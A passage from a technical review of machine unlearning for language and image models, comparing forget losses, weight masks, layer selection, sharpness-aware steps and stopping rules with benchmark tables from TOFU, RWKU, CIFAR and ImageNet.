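|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

At the start of training, "No idea" is very unlikely and the retain gradient is zero because the model has not changed yet. Under KL, the forget gradient is largest at this point, when there is no retain gradient to oppose it. Under JensUn, the forget gradient starts near zero, so the retain gradient can grow alongside it. AdamW's rescaling weakens this argument in principle, but measurements during training were consistent with it. The two gradients stayed close in size under JensUn and the model's general answers stayed good, whereas under KL the quality of those answers dropped early and never recovered.

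*Unlearning That Lasts* tested the methods on 100 facts about five historical events, including the *Challenger* disaster and the Cod Wars, with Llama-3.2-3B. A fact counts as remembered if any rewording of the question draws it out. The win rate compares answers to general instructions with the original model's, and 50% means equal quality:

| Method | Facts remembered | Retained questions correct | Win rate |
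|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 60.1% | 50% |
| Descent-ascent | 2% | 46.8% | 22% |
| NPO | 6% | 44.8% | 27% |
| SimNPO | 32% | 50.4% | 10% |
| KL towards "No idea" | 1% | 51.3% | 36% |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 48% |

JensUn's forgetting also lasted best when the experimenters fine-tuned the models again on unrelated facts. The JensUn model then recalled 3% of the forgotten facts, compared with 40% for KL and 51% for descent-ascent. Refusals spread only a little to related retained questions, where about 4% of the model's answers were refusals or repeated refusal words, though this rose to 9% for questions close to the Cod Wars.

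It did more harm to retained knowledge on RWKU, the benchmark about famous people. Accuracy on direct questions about ten people to be forgotten fell from 78.6% to 6.1%, but accuracy on related facts also fell, from 60.8% to 42.4%.

The paper's learning-rate search used longer runs on the same historical facts, without paraphrases in the training data:

| Method | Learning rate | Facts remembered | Retained questions correct | Win rate |
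|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 76% | 52.6% | 50% |
| Descent-ascent | 0.000005 | 42% | 60.4% | 26% |
| Descent-ascent | 0.00001 | 0% | 58.9% | 21% |
| NPO | 0.000007 | 11% | 24.8% | 15% |
| NPO | 0.00001 | 1% | 14.9% | 11% |
| KL towards "No idea" | 0.000001 | 66% | 48.1% | 42% |
| KL towards "No idea" | 0.000003 | 1% | 22.1% | 35% |
| SimNPO | 0.00002 | 29% | 70.2% | 12% |
| SimNPO | 0.00005 | 8% | 55.4% | 1% |
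| JensUn | 0.000009 | 1% | 44.8% | 50% |
| JensUn | 0.00001 | 0% | 49.2% | 48% |

Descent-ascent and SimNPO could beat the original model on the retained questions here because those questions come from the training data. JensUn only tries to reproduce the original answers. It looks by far the steadiest method in the table, but its two learning rates are nearly the same, so we can't tell from the search how it behaves at a higher rate.

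### The same methods on TOFU

*Learning What to Forget* compared these losses on Llama-3.2-1B with ten TOFU authors to forget. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word on its own. It is 1 if the question alone produces the whole answer and 0.5 if the model needs the first half as a prompt. The paraphrase column gives the judge's score, out of 100, for the most revealing answer to any rewording:

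| Method | Extraction, forgotten answers | Extraction, retained answers | Paraphrase score, forgotten authors | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.737 | 90.5 | 50% |
| Descent-ascent (GradDiff) | 0.178 | 0.620 | 68.6 | 50.5% |
| NPO | 0.100 | 0.644 | 47.5 | 53.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.121 | 0.689 | 54.6 | 54.5% |
| WGA | 0.076 | 0.746 | 53.0 | 49% |
| SatImp | 0.061 | 0.690 | 47.9 | 57% |
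| ATWU | 0.041 | 0.696 | 37.5 | 60.5% |
| JensUn | 0.047 | 0.208 | 0.0 | 25% |

This is good evidence for damping. NPO, SimNPO, WGA, SatImp and ATWU all forgot more than descent-ascent and kept more of the retained answers. WGA beat the original model on retained answers, presumably because the retain loss trains on answers of that kind. The differences among the five are less certain, since each figure comes from a single run.

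Extraction strength also makes forgetting look more complete than it is, because a single wrong word at the end of an otherwise perfect answer gives a score of zero. WGA cut extraction strength by about 90%, but its paraphrase score stayed above half the original.

JensUn is the exception. It heavily damaged performance on the retained authors, although it had the best balance of all the methods in its own paper. The most likely reason is its learning rate of about 0.00004, which is four times the rate in that paper's tests on historical facts, 50 times its rate on RWKU, and the highest of any method in this comparison. The search for settings had excluded the lowest rates because JensUn forgot too little at them. When *Learning What to Forget* ran JensUn on RWKU at a rate of about 0.0000015, its win rate was a healthy 46.5%.

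The tuning procedure probably made the results worse. Settings tuned on the 20-author task were reused for the ten-author task. With 20 authors, JensUn's extraction strength on retained answers was 0.570, which is poor but well above 0.208. Ten epochs on the smaller forget set contain only about 63 updates instead of 125, so the model may have had too little training on retained answers to recover. The tuning also compared settings by extraction strength alone, which doesn't measure damage to general conversation. On an eight-billion-parameter model with ten authors, JensUn kept extraction strength on retained answers at 0.924, but its win rate was only 29%.

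Another possible cause is answer length. The historical facts have answers of a word or two, while TOFU's are full sentences, so on TOFU the model learns to write "No idea" over and over. This might explain why its general answers became repetitive, but neither paper tests it.

In Yin and colleagues' run with 20 authors and a model of the same size, JensUn caused little forgetting. The model's average over four measures of remembering was 0.708, compared with 0.296 for NPO, and its utility stayed high at 0.582. Across three papers, the same loss has produced clean forgetting, almost no forgetting and a ruined model. A bounded loss limits the value of the objective, but it doesn't limit how far the weights move or what else changes during training.

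### Where the losses stall

A loss that weakens as forgetting proceeds can also weaken too early. Yin and colleagues looked for this by measuring the margin at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. The margin is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor. They tested fourteen methods on three sizes of Llama 3, including NPO, seven NPO variants, SimNPO, JensUn and descent-ascent. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the margin on forgotten answers was still higher than the retrained model's. The exception was descent-ascent on the largest model, where the margin fell below that level only because the model collapsed. Yin and colleagues call this barrier the margin cliff.

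They explain it as a balance between the forget and retain losses. Forgotten and retained texts share a lot of wording, so the retain loss tends to keep the probability of forgotten answers up too. On TOFU, about 44% of the two-word sequences in the forgotten questions and answers also occur in the retained ones. If the forget loss pushes a token's probability $p$ down with strength $p$, and the retain loss pushes it up with a constant strength of 0.05, $p$ stops falling at 0.05 no matter how many epochs are run, even if the retrained model would give 0.001.

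This explains why NPO and JensUn stopped above the retrained model's margin, since their gradients vanish as the old answer becomes unlikely. It can't be the whole explanation, because descent-ascent and several other methods also stopped above that margin, and their gradients don't vanish. For those methods, the proof assumes that the retain loss keeps the forgotten answers likely enough, so the theory is less well supported than the observation.

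It doesn't contradict the evidence of overshooting either. The margin concerns one uncertain token per answer, and a model can retain too much at that token while its loss on the rest of the answer is too high.

The stall matters if someone can fine-tune the model later. The further above the retrained model's margin a method stopped, the more forgotten answers the model recovered after training on 20 of them, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.91. NPO's success on forget quality didn't carry over to these tests. On the one-billion-parameter model with 20 authors, all fourteen methods fell below the 0.05 threshold, and the best scored about 0.001.

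Yin and colleagues' remedy, Margin Calibration, adds a loss term whose strength depends on the distance to the retrained model's margin, so it stays strong until the model gets there. On the same model, it reduced the average overlap with the correct answers after the 20-example attack from 0.41 to 0.18. But getting past the stall also brought back the lost utility and overshooting that damping was supposed to prevent. Average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11, and the margins ended up 30.8 below the retrained model's on average. The new term does nothing to raise a margin that has fallen too far.

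### Similar answers take over

One objection to NPO in particular is that rewordings of the old answer gain the probability it loses, a squeezing effect that Li and colleagues found. The same happens with single words. Removing a token of probability $p_t$ raises the runner-up's probability from $p_s$ to $p_s/(1-p_t)$, according to the formula in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026). For example, if a model completes "Her father was a" with "doctor" at 0.90 and "physician" at 0.06, removing "doctor" raises "physician" to 0.60.

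Damping makes this worse in one respect, because NPO's factor depends only on the probability of the old answer. Once "doctor" is very unlikely, the push almost disappears, however likely "physician" has become. Plain ascent keeps going and eventually lowers the probability of "physician" too, along with everything else.

*ReLearn* reports both stages in Llama 2. After NPO, the original model's second most likely token became the most likely, while gradient ascent went further and spread the probability over random tokens. Gemma had originally given nearly all the probability to a single token, so suppressing that token spread the probability over random ones straight away. The squeezing effect should therefore be strongest where the model already had a second way of giving the answer.

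JensUn avoids this problem by specifying which output should become more probable, which may be why paraphrased questions recovered none of the forgotten information on TOFU. But it trains the model to answer "No idea", whereas a retrained model usually makes up a plausible answer about an author who wasn't in its training data.

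## Restricting which weights change and how sharply

A forget loss determines how strongly an update changes an answer, but the update can still change every weight in the network. Other methods restrict the update itself by freezing most of the weights, shrinking the parts of the gradient that retained data also depends on, or favouring weight values around which the loss changes slowly.

### Masks based on the forget set or the retain set

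SalUn, which Fan, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes the gradient of the original model's loss on the forget set and marks each weight $w_i$ where that gradient is large:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\partial L_{\text{forget}} / \partial w_i\right| \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It then trains only the marked weights, using random wrong labels for the forget set and correct labels for the retain set. The threshold $\gamma$ controls how many weights are marked.

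Ding and colleagues object that some of the marked weights may matter just as much to the retained data. Their retention-based mask looks at the retain set instead. It freezes the weights with large gradients there and lets the rest change:

| Gradient on the forget set | Gradient on the retain set | SalUn | Retention-based mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Can change | Can change |
| Large | Large | Can change | Frozen |
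| Small | Large | Frozen | Frozen |
| Small | Small | Frozen | Can change |

The most important difference between the masks is how they treat weights used for both the forget set and the retain set. SalUn trains these weights on the random labels, and only the retain loss protects them. The retention-based mask protects them completely, but they also keep whatever the model learned from the forget set through them.

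Ding and colleagues defend their choice with the linear regression model in which they had shown that retain-only training forgets nothing. This time they set some of the original weights to zero before fine-tuning on retained data. Suppose there is one retained example, $x_r = (1, 1, 0)$, and one forgotten example, $x_f = (0, 1, 1)$, both with a target of 2. They share only the middle feature:

| Model | Weights | Prediction for the retained example | Prediction for the forgotten example |
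|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.67, 1.33, 0.67) | 2 | 2 |
| Retrained | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Last weight removed | (0.67, 1.33, 0) | 2 | 1.33 |
| Last two weights removed | (0.67, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0 |
| Last two removed, then fine-tuned | (1.33, 0.67, 0) | 2 | 0.67 |

Removing only the last weight does not change the retained prediction. Removing the shared weight as well lowers it to 0.67. Fine-tuning restores it here only because the fine-tuning data includes the retained example. By the general theorem, the retain loss stays at zero if the shared weights are kept, but removing them raises it unless the fine-tuning sample covers everything needed for the retain set.

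The effect on forgetting is not negligible in this example, although Ding and colleagues consider it so. The model that keeps the shared weight forgets less than the retrained model, and the one that drops it forgets more.

The theorem also assumes that we know which features belong to which set. We couldn't learn this from gradients in the linear model, because the gradients on both sets are zero at the original weights. In a real classifier, the mask has to rely on the small gradients that remain after training.

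In their experiments, the choice of mask made little difference to retained data. These are the averages over five runs for random pictures from CIFAR-100:

| Model | Forgotten pictures correct | Retained pictures correct | Test pictures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 75.3% | 100% | 74.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set only | 99.9% | 100% | 75.5% |
| SalUn | 72.3% | 98.7% | 69.0% |
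| Retention-based mask | 76.5% | 98.7% | 69.2% |

The retention-based mask came closer to the retrained model on the forgotten pictures, but both masks lost more than five points of test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the retention-based mask had slightly lower test accuracy than SalUn, both when forgetting random pictures and when forgetting a whole class. The comparison doesn't include random labels without a mask, so it can't show how much of the forgetting comes from the masks and how much from the labels.

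### Choosing whole layers

Some methods choose whole layers to change instead of single weights. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) introduced FOM-UL, which scores each layer by dividing the size of its forget gradient by the size of its retain gradient. A layer with a forget gradient of 6 and a retain gradient of 3 scores 2, while a layer with gradients of 2 and 0.5 scores 4. FOM-UL would pick the second layer, even though it has less effect on the answers to be forgotten, because changing it does less harm to performance on the retained data.

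FOM-UL begins with a few high-scoring layers and adds more if the model has not unlearned enough. It updates those layers using gradient ascent on the forget set, a loss that moves the outputs away from the original outputs, and ordinary training on retained data.

Ranjan and colleagues also tried their layer selection with other forget losses. The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the factual questions in TOFU. SURE is another method that trains only a small part of the model. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

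| Method | Remaining memorisation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| Descent-ascent on all weights | 42.4 | 20.7 |
| SURE with gradient ascent | 20.8 | 19.8 |
| FOM-UL's layers with gradient ascent | 29.6 | 24.2 |
| FOM-UL with all its losses | 12.4 | 29.0 |

The two rows with gradient ascent are the fairest comparison of where to make the update. SURE removed more, while updating FOM-UL's layers preserved more utility. The results in the last row look much better than either, but that method also adds another loss, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to layer selection.

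Concentrating the update in fewer weights may also help it survive quantization, in which developers round a model's weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. If the rounding step is 0.1, an unlearning update that moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34 disappears because both numbers round to 0.3, but an update to 0.36 survives because it rounds to 0.4. Rounding therefore erases many tiny changes spread over the whole network more easily than a few large ones.

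Rounding to four bits raised remaining memorisation under descent-ascent from 42.4 to 59.4, slightly above the original model's score before rounding. Under FOM-UL, it rose from 12.4 to 24.4. FOM-UL still removed much more memorisation than descent-ascent, but no longer more than SURE with negative preference optimization, which scored 24.2. FOM-UL's utility also fell, from 29.0 to 20.4.

### Damping shared directions

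Even a well-chosen layer contains features that the model uses for both the forget set and the retained data. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) therefore lets all the feed-forward layers change and filters the directions of the update.

In each of these layers, the gradient is a sum over tokens:

$$G = \sum_t g_t\, a_t^\top$$

Here $a_t$ is the layer's input for token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Some directions dominate the sum because they are active on nearly every token. Sondej and colleagues examined the directions in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using texts about dangerous biology as the forget set. The strongest corresponded to common words such as "the" and "in" and to broad subject words such as "virus". Specific technical terms appeared in the weaker directions.

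In one layer, the 50 strongest directions in the forget set also accounted for 36% of the variation in the retained data. An update along these directions damages general ability and removes little that is specific to the forget set. Fine-tuning can also restore the knowledge along the same directions. Sondej and colleagues measured how much of each update fell along those 50, as a share of the update within all the directions they analysed. The share was 34% for a simulated attacker, between 33% and 41% for existing unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect.

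It does this with singular value decomposition, which splits the gradient into perpendicular directions $v_i$ and gives each a strength $\lambda_i$. RepSelect takes the 512 strongest and shrinks the part of $a$ that lies along each one:

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 strengths. With just three directions of strengths 10, 4 and 1, for example, an input with components 5, 2 and 1 becomes 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The weakest direction started with the smallest component and now has the largest. RepSelect does the same to the output gradients, then makes a single step of plain gradient ascent, so the loss has no chance to run away over many steps.

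To compare methods fairly, Sondej and colleagues limited how much each could change a model's predictions on Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on similar harmful material and measured how likely the forgotten answers had become. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect lowered this probability at least four times as much as the best of five other methods, with a median of ten times. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within one or two percent of the original models'.

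Some of the absolute changes are less impressive than the ratios. A ratio can be large because the competing method is weak, and under this strict limit negative preference optimization and RMU barely suppressed the Llama model's answers about biology. On a dataset of harmful replies about animals, RepSelect left the average probability of each token only 13% below the original model's after the attack. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds across tokens, so a 50-token reply would be about a thousandth as likely as before.

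The ablation is the clearest evidence for filtering because it keeps the same ascent loss. Without the damping, gradient ascent failed to unlearn within the limit.

Based on later tests, they recommended taking the directions from the retain set and dividing by $\lambda_i^2$ instead of $\lambda_i$. This supports Ding and colleagues' preference for the retain set, though the advantage again depended on the data. When the Qwen model was trained to forget famous people, the answer probability after the attack was 23.8% with directions from the retain set and 37.5% with directions from the forget set. On dangerous biology and cybersecurity, the two versions differed by less than a point.

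The recommended version approximates the update that most lowers the probability of forgotten answers for a given change on retained data. That update divides each direction by its variance on the retained data, which the squared strengths approximate.

### Whether the updates reach the right weights

A mask or layer score is a guess about where a network stores something. Checking it against another attribution method would only show whether the two agree. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing where in the network the data will be stored before the model learns it.

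They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of general text and invented personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while general text could change all of them. Three groups then supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set.

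For each unlearning method, they checked whether its updates targeted the weights that held the forgotten details. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from this group looks more affected than one from outside it, so 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect targeting. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, although it removed the addresses almost as well as any method tested. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, the two methods that first try to locate the knowledge, were no more precise. Like FOM-UL, MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the network where the forget and retain sets differ.

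Boglioni and colleagues then gave descent-ascent the true list of weights and let it change only those. It scored 0.915, and the model forgot the addresses while keeping the retained details and most of its general ability. The forgetting also held up best when they fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked for the forgotten addresses again. So even a simple loss can work well when the update changes the right weights. But the other methods used different losses, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the success came from the list.

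However, resisting recovery doesn't always require such precision. On phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the version with the true list did.

The artificial storage also makes the test unusually hard for methods that choose whole layers. The selected weights are scattered randomly across the network, so every layer holds about the same share of them and choosing layers can't work much better than chance. A network that learned the details normally might store them in fewer places, or spread them so widely that no small group of weights contains them. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility for ordinary dense models. They did not test SalUn, FOM-UL or RepSelect.

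### Sharpness-aware steps

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 for ordinary training, looks for weights where the loss is low and stays low after small changes to them. For example, the losses $50w^2$ and $0.5w^2$ both have their minimum at $w = 0$, but moving the weight by 0.1 raises the first to 0.5 and the second only to 0.005. SAM favours the second, flatter minimum because models at flatter minima usually generalise better.

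Each SAM step first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the weights from before the move:

$$\hat{w} = w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(\hat{w})$$

In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) studied descent-ascent with these steps. They analysed a small network trained on pictures in which one patch carries a signal for the picture's class and the other patches contain random noise. A network that learns the signal can classify new pictures, whereas learning the noise amounts to memorising particular training pictures.

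For a retained picture, SAM's trial move weakens the neurons that link the picture's noise to the correct class. With a suitable $\rho$, their response to the noise falls below zero. Because they are ReLU neurons, they then output zero and pass back no gradient, so they don't learn from the noise.

Descent-ascent flips the sign of the loss for a picture in the forget set, so SAM's trial move strengthens the same response. The neurons stay active, and the network learns to use the picture's noise to misclassify it. Tang and Khanna prove that SAM still resists fitting noise in the retain set but overfits the forget set about as much as ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

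They also conclude that SAM needs less weight on the retain loss, because it learns the signal in retained pictures faster. Their objective multiplies the average retain loss by $\alpha$ and the average forget loss by $1-\alpha$. For the signal to keep growing, they require

$$\alpha \ge \frac{n_r}{n_r + n_f}$$

where $n_r$ and $n_f$ are the sizes of the two sets. Forgetting 3,000 of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training pictures gives a threshold of 0.94.

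The exact threshold is doubtful. The proof assumes that the gradients of all the retained pictures have the same total as those of all the forgotten ones, even though the two sets differ in size. If the gradients are instead equal per picture, the calculation gives 0.5, because every batch contains as many forgotten pictures as retained ones. In the experiments, unlearning began to fail while $\alpha$ was still above the paper's threshold. The experiments do support the comparison between optimisers. As $\alpha$ fell, models that used SGD for both training and unlearning collapsed first, and models that used a version of SAM for both lasted longest.

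### How the combined score works

Tang and Khanna measured success with a "tug-of-war" score, which multiplies three comparisons with the retrained model. If $R$, $F$ and $T$ are the unlearned model's accuracies on retained, forgotten and test pictures, and the starred letters are the retrained model's, the score is

$$\big(1-(R^*-R)\big)\,\big(1-(F-F^*)\big)\,\big(1-(T^*-T)\big)$$

The score is a percentage. A model that matches the retrained model exactly scores 100, but other combinations of accuracies can also score 100 because the differences keep their signs. Suppose a retrained model gets 100% of retained pictures right, 60% of forgotten ones and 76% of test ones. An unlearned model with 98%, 60% and 74% scores 96. A second unlearned model with the same retained and test accuracies, but 10% on forgotten pictures, scores 144. Earlier versions of the score used absolute differences and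 would give this second model 48.

Tang and Khanna kept the signs to avoid penalising a model for beating the retrained one on test data, but this also rewards overshooting.

The experiments used a ResNet-50 network, with forget sets of 3,000 pictures from CIFAR-100 or 60,000 from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Each dataset had three forget sets, containing the most memorised pictures, the least memorised and a group in between. A picture counts as highly memorised if models usually classify it correctly after training on it but not after training without it.

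On models originally trained with SGD, sharpness-aware steps raised descent-ascent's average score from 81.8 to 83.1 on CIFAR-100 and from 83.8 to 84.8 on ImageNet. These figures use ASAM, a version of SAM that adjusts the trial move to the size of each weight. The optimiser used to train the original model had a larger effect. On CIFAR-100, descent-ascent with ordinary steps averaged between 72.8 and 84.8 depending on that optimiser.

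The improvement came mainly from better accuracy on retained and test pictures. SGD often lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures further than SAM did. A separate CIFAR-100 comparison used KLoM, which penalises overshooting. On average, SGD sometimes came closer to retraining on the forget set, while SAM came closer on retained and test pictures. At the 95th percentile, SAM was closer in every setting. This is better evidence for SAM than the tug-of-war score.

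The same experiments help fill the gap in Ding and colleagues' comparison, because they include random labels with and without SalUn's mask. The mask helped in some cases, but not reliably. With ordinary steps on CIFAR-100, it made almost no difference when SGD had trained the original model, with an average of 75.1 without the mask and 74.9 with it. When a version of SAM had trained the model, the mask raised the average by about 2.5 to 5 points. On ImageNet, the average was about 12 points lower with the mask, whichever optimiser had trained the model, but the learning rates also differed, so the mask may not explain the whole difference. With SGD training on ImageNet, SalUn scored 95.0 on the least memorised pictures but only 45.0 on the most memorised.

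### Overfitting the forget set on purpose

Since SGD overfits the forget set and often forgets it more thoroughly, Tang and Khanna suggest overfitting deliberately, but only in part of the network. Their method, Sharp MinMax, divides the weights into two groups. It trains one group on the retain set with SAM. It updates the other by gradient ascent on the forget set, favoring sharp regions of the loss instead of flat ones, so that the changes fit the specific forgotten images and generalize poorly to others.

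The forgetting group contained 5% of the weights on ImageNet and 30% on CIFAR-100. In the paper's description of the implementation, this group contains the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, but in the pseudocode it contains those with the smallest. So it is unclear whether the method changes the weights that matter most to the forget set or least.

These are the scores on ImageNet for models originally trained with SGD:

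| Method | Most memorised | In between | Least memorised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent-ascent, SGD | 78.8 | 84.2 | 88.5 | 83.8 |
| Descent-ascent, ASAM | 79.0 | 83.4 | 92.2 | 84.8 |
| Sharp MinMax, SGD | 73.4 | 80.9 | 86.3 | 80.2 |
| Sharp MinMax, ASAM | 86.7 | 87.3 | 89.7 | 87.9 |

Dividing the network lowered the score when both groups used ordinary steps, so the split alone doesn't explain Sharp MinMax's success. On CIFAR-100, the version with ordinary steps averaged 76.8, which was also worse than descent-ascent. The full method reached 89.6 there when half the weights were in the forgetting group.

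The comparison doesn't isolate deliberate overfitting either. Moving from SGD to ASAM changes both groups, with flatter training on the retained data and sharper training on the forget set, and either change could have raised the score. A fairer test would use SAM for the retained data in both versions and compare plain ascent with sharpness maximisation in the forgetting group. It would also use KLoM or absolute differences, because a method designed to overfit the forget set is most likely to benefit from a score that rewards overshooting.

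Tang and Khanna limit their case for overfitting to the removal of exact examples, such as when a privacy law requires it. To remove a concept, they say, forgetting still has to generalize. The distinction is sensible. A model retrained without one photograph of a cat still recognises similar cats, so an update that affects only that photograph can be exactly what is needed. But if the aim is to remove knowledge of an invented author, an update that narrow leaves the facts available through a reworded question. Their main experiments all concern sets of individual pictures, so the point about concepts rests on argument alone.

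Overfitting can go too far even for exact examples. Tang and Khanna acknowledge that gradient ascent, unlike retraining, encourages wrong answers, and that this mismatch could leak information. The danger should be greatest for pictures that the model barely memorised, because a retrained model would still classify most of them correctly. A retrained model often misclassifies highly memorised pictures, so the update can remove more before it overshoots. Sharp MinMax also made its largest gain on those pictures, scoring almost eight points higher than descent-ascent on ImageNet, compared with about one point higher on the least memorised.

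## Deciding when to stop

After choosing which weights can change, developers must decide how long to train them. In ordinary training, they often use early stopping. They set aside validation data, measure the loss on it after every epoch and keep the model with the lowest loss. If the validation losses are 0.90, 0.60, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70, they keep the third model, because the later ones have begun to overfit.

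Early stopping works in ordinary training because the validation loss measures what the developer wants, good predictions on new data, and starts to rise when training has gone on too long. The forget loss has no such turning point. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.20, 0.90 and then 4.00, any of these values could be the right place to stop, depending on the retrained model's loss (the missing targets problem). The distance between the fine-tuned model and the retrained model does fall and then rise, but nobody can measure it without retraining.

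Performance on retained data can show when unlearning has begun to do harm, but not when the model has forgotten enough. Kurmanji and colleagues stop the basic version of SCRUB when the forget error has risen without increasing the retain error. This suits the removal of a bias, but for privacy it can leave the forget error much too high.

The right stopping point also depends on the learning rate. In the two-answer model of gradient ascent, the probability of the correct answer takes about 35 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.6. At ten times the learning rate, it takes three or four steps. At a hundred times the rate, a single step reduces the probability from 0.80 to 0.35, so the run can skip the range between 0.8 and 0.6.

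Some runs have no good stopping point. Kurmanji and colleagues tried different schedules for SCRUB on 500 CIFAR-10 images. With too few forget epochs, the forget error fell again. With equal numbers of forget and retain epochs and no extra retain epochs at the end, the forget error was never high while the errors on retained and validation data were low.

### Rewinding to the error on unseen data

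SCRUB+R, the version for privacy, uses unseen pictures to estimate how high the forget error should be:

1. Collect validation pictures of the same kind as the forget set. If the forget set contains only cats, use only cats.
2. Run SCRUB as usual and save a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after every epoch.
3. Measure the last model's error on the validation pictures.
4. Return the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

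Suppose that the last of five checkpoints misclassifies 24% of the unseen cats:

| Checkpoint | Error on the forget set | Distance from 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 22 points |
| 2 | 9% | 15 points |
| 3 | 21% | 3 points |
| 4 | 46% | 22 points |
| 5 | 72% | 48 points |

SCRUB+R returns the third checkpoint. The method assumes that the last checkpoint has forgotten as much as it can about the forget set, and therefore recognises unseen cats only through what it learned from the retain set.

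The original model's error is the wrong reference when the forget set is a whole class, even though unlearning hasn't damaged that model. The original model recognises unseen pictures of the class because it trained on the forget set, whereas a retrained model would get them all wrong. The last model's error is also unreliable if unlearning has made it worse at recognising cats in general. If the damage raised its validation error from 24% to 40%, SCRUB+R would return the fourth checkpoint, with a forget error of 46%.

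Kurmanji and colleagues tested rewinding on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures from one class, using a ResNet and the simple membership attack, for which 50% is ideal. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Error on forgotten pictures | Error on test pictures | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 29.3% | 17.4% | 54.0% |
| Original | 0% | 17.4% | 65.3% |
| Descent-ascent | 45.3% | 21.7% | 66.7% |
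| Only the last block retrained | 13.7% | 19.8% | 53.0% |
| SCRUB | 71.7% | 17.0% | 78.0% |
| SCRUB+R | 19.3% | 17.5% | 58.7% |

Rewinding removed most of the privacy leak that SCRUB had created, and test accuracy barely fell. On average, though, it went back too far, leaving the forget error ten points below the retrained model's. The forget error also varied widely across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

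In a separate test with a stronger, per-example attack, SCRUB+R gave the best protection of the methods compared. To save computation, the researchers didn't rewind in this test and instead kept only SCRUB runs whose forget error was within ten points of the validation error. The result therefore supports the criterion but doesn't test the rewinding procedure.

Rewinding matters most when the forget set is a small part of a class. The retain set then still contains many similar pictures, so the model recognises unseen ones and the reference error is low. When the task was to forget a whole class, the last checkpoint was already the best match, so SCRUB+R changed nothing.

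The measurements become too coarse when the forget set has only a few pictures. On CIFAR-100, with a larger network and ten pictures to forget, each picture accounts for ten percentage points of error. Rewinding lowered the average forget error only from 45% to 40%, while the retrained model's was 19%. Attack accuracy rose from 56% to 61%, but it varied by almost 20 points between runs. With 20 pictures, rewinding lowered the forget error from 29% to 23%, close to the retrained model's 19.5%, and attack accuracy from 54.5% to 49.5%.

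SCRUB+R can only return to an earlier checkpoint, so it cannot help when the final model has forgotten too little. Kurmanji and colleagues say this can happen because they tuned SCRUB to protect accuracy on the retained and validation data. Saving every checkpoint also takes a lot of storage for language models, since each copy of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

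### Thresholds from unseen text

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) also uses unseen data as its reference. It applies plain gradient ascent to make GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, forget 200-token passages. A passage counts as forgotten when two scores are no higher than their averages on text outside the training data.

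The first score, memorisation accuracy, is the share of the passage's tokens that the model ranks first when given the true text before them. For the second, extraction likelihood, the model is given only the beginning of the passage and generates the rest. The score is the share of $n$-token sequences in its continuation that also occur in the true one, averaged over every possible length of the beginning.

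For example, suppose the true continuation is "lives at 12 Elm Road" and the model writes "lives at 14 Elm Road". If each word is one token, the output contains four two-word sequences, and two of them ("lives at" and "Elm Road") occur in the true text, so the score for $n = 2$ is 0.5. For $n = 3$ the score is zero. With a larger $n$, therefore, only longer copied stretches count as a leak.

This rule applies to each passage separately, which is an advantage over averaging across the whole forget set. But all passages share the same two thresholds, while a retrained model's score would vary between passages. A retrained model could predict much of a standard software licence from the many other copies and variants in the retain set, so pushing the licence's score down to the average for unseen text would put it below the retrained model's score. For a private phone number, the average for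 ordinary text may be too high a threshold, because a model that had never seen the number would score close to zero on its digits.

The thresholds are also only upper limits, so a ruined model that writes nonsense passes both. The rule is therefore useful only if training stops as soon as the model falls below them, and even then it does not measure harm. Jang and colleagues checked for harm separately, on nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks, and found little or none in the larger models. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, the most extreme result was an improvement from 57.4% to 67.5% for the model with 1.3 billion parameters. A short run of plain ascent therefore does not always cause collapse. However, forgetting many passages at once did substantial damage, which was reduced by splitting the passages into chunks and forgetting one chunk at a time.

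### Sensitivity and accuracy

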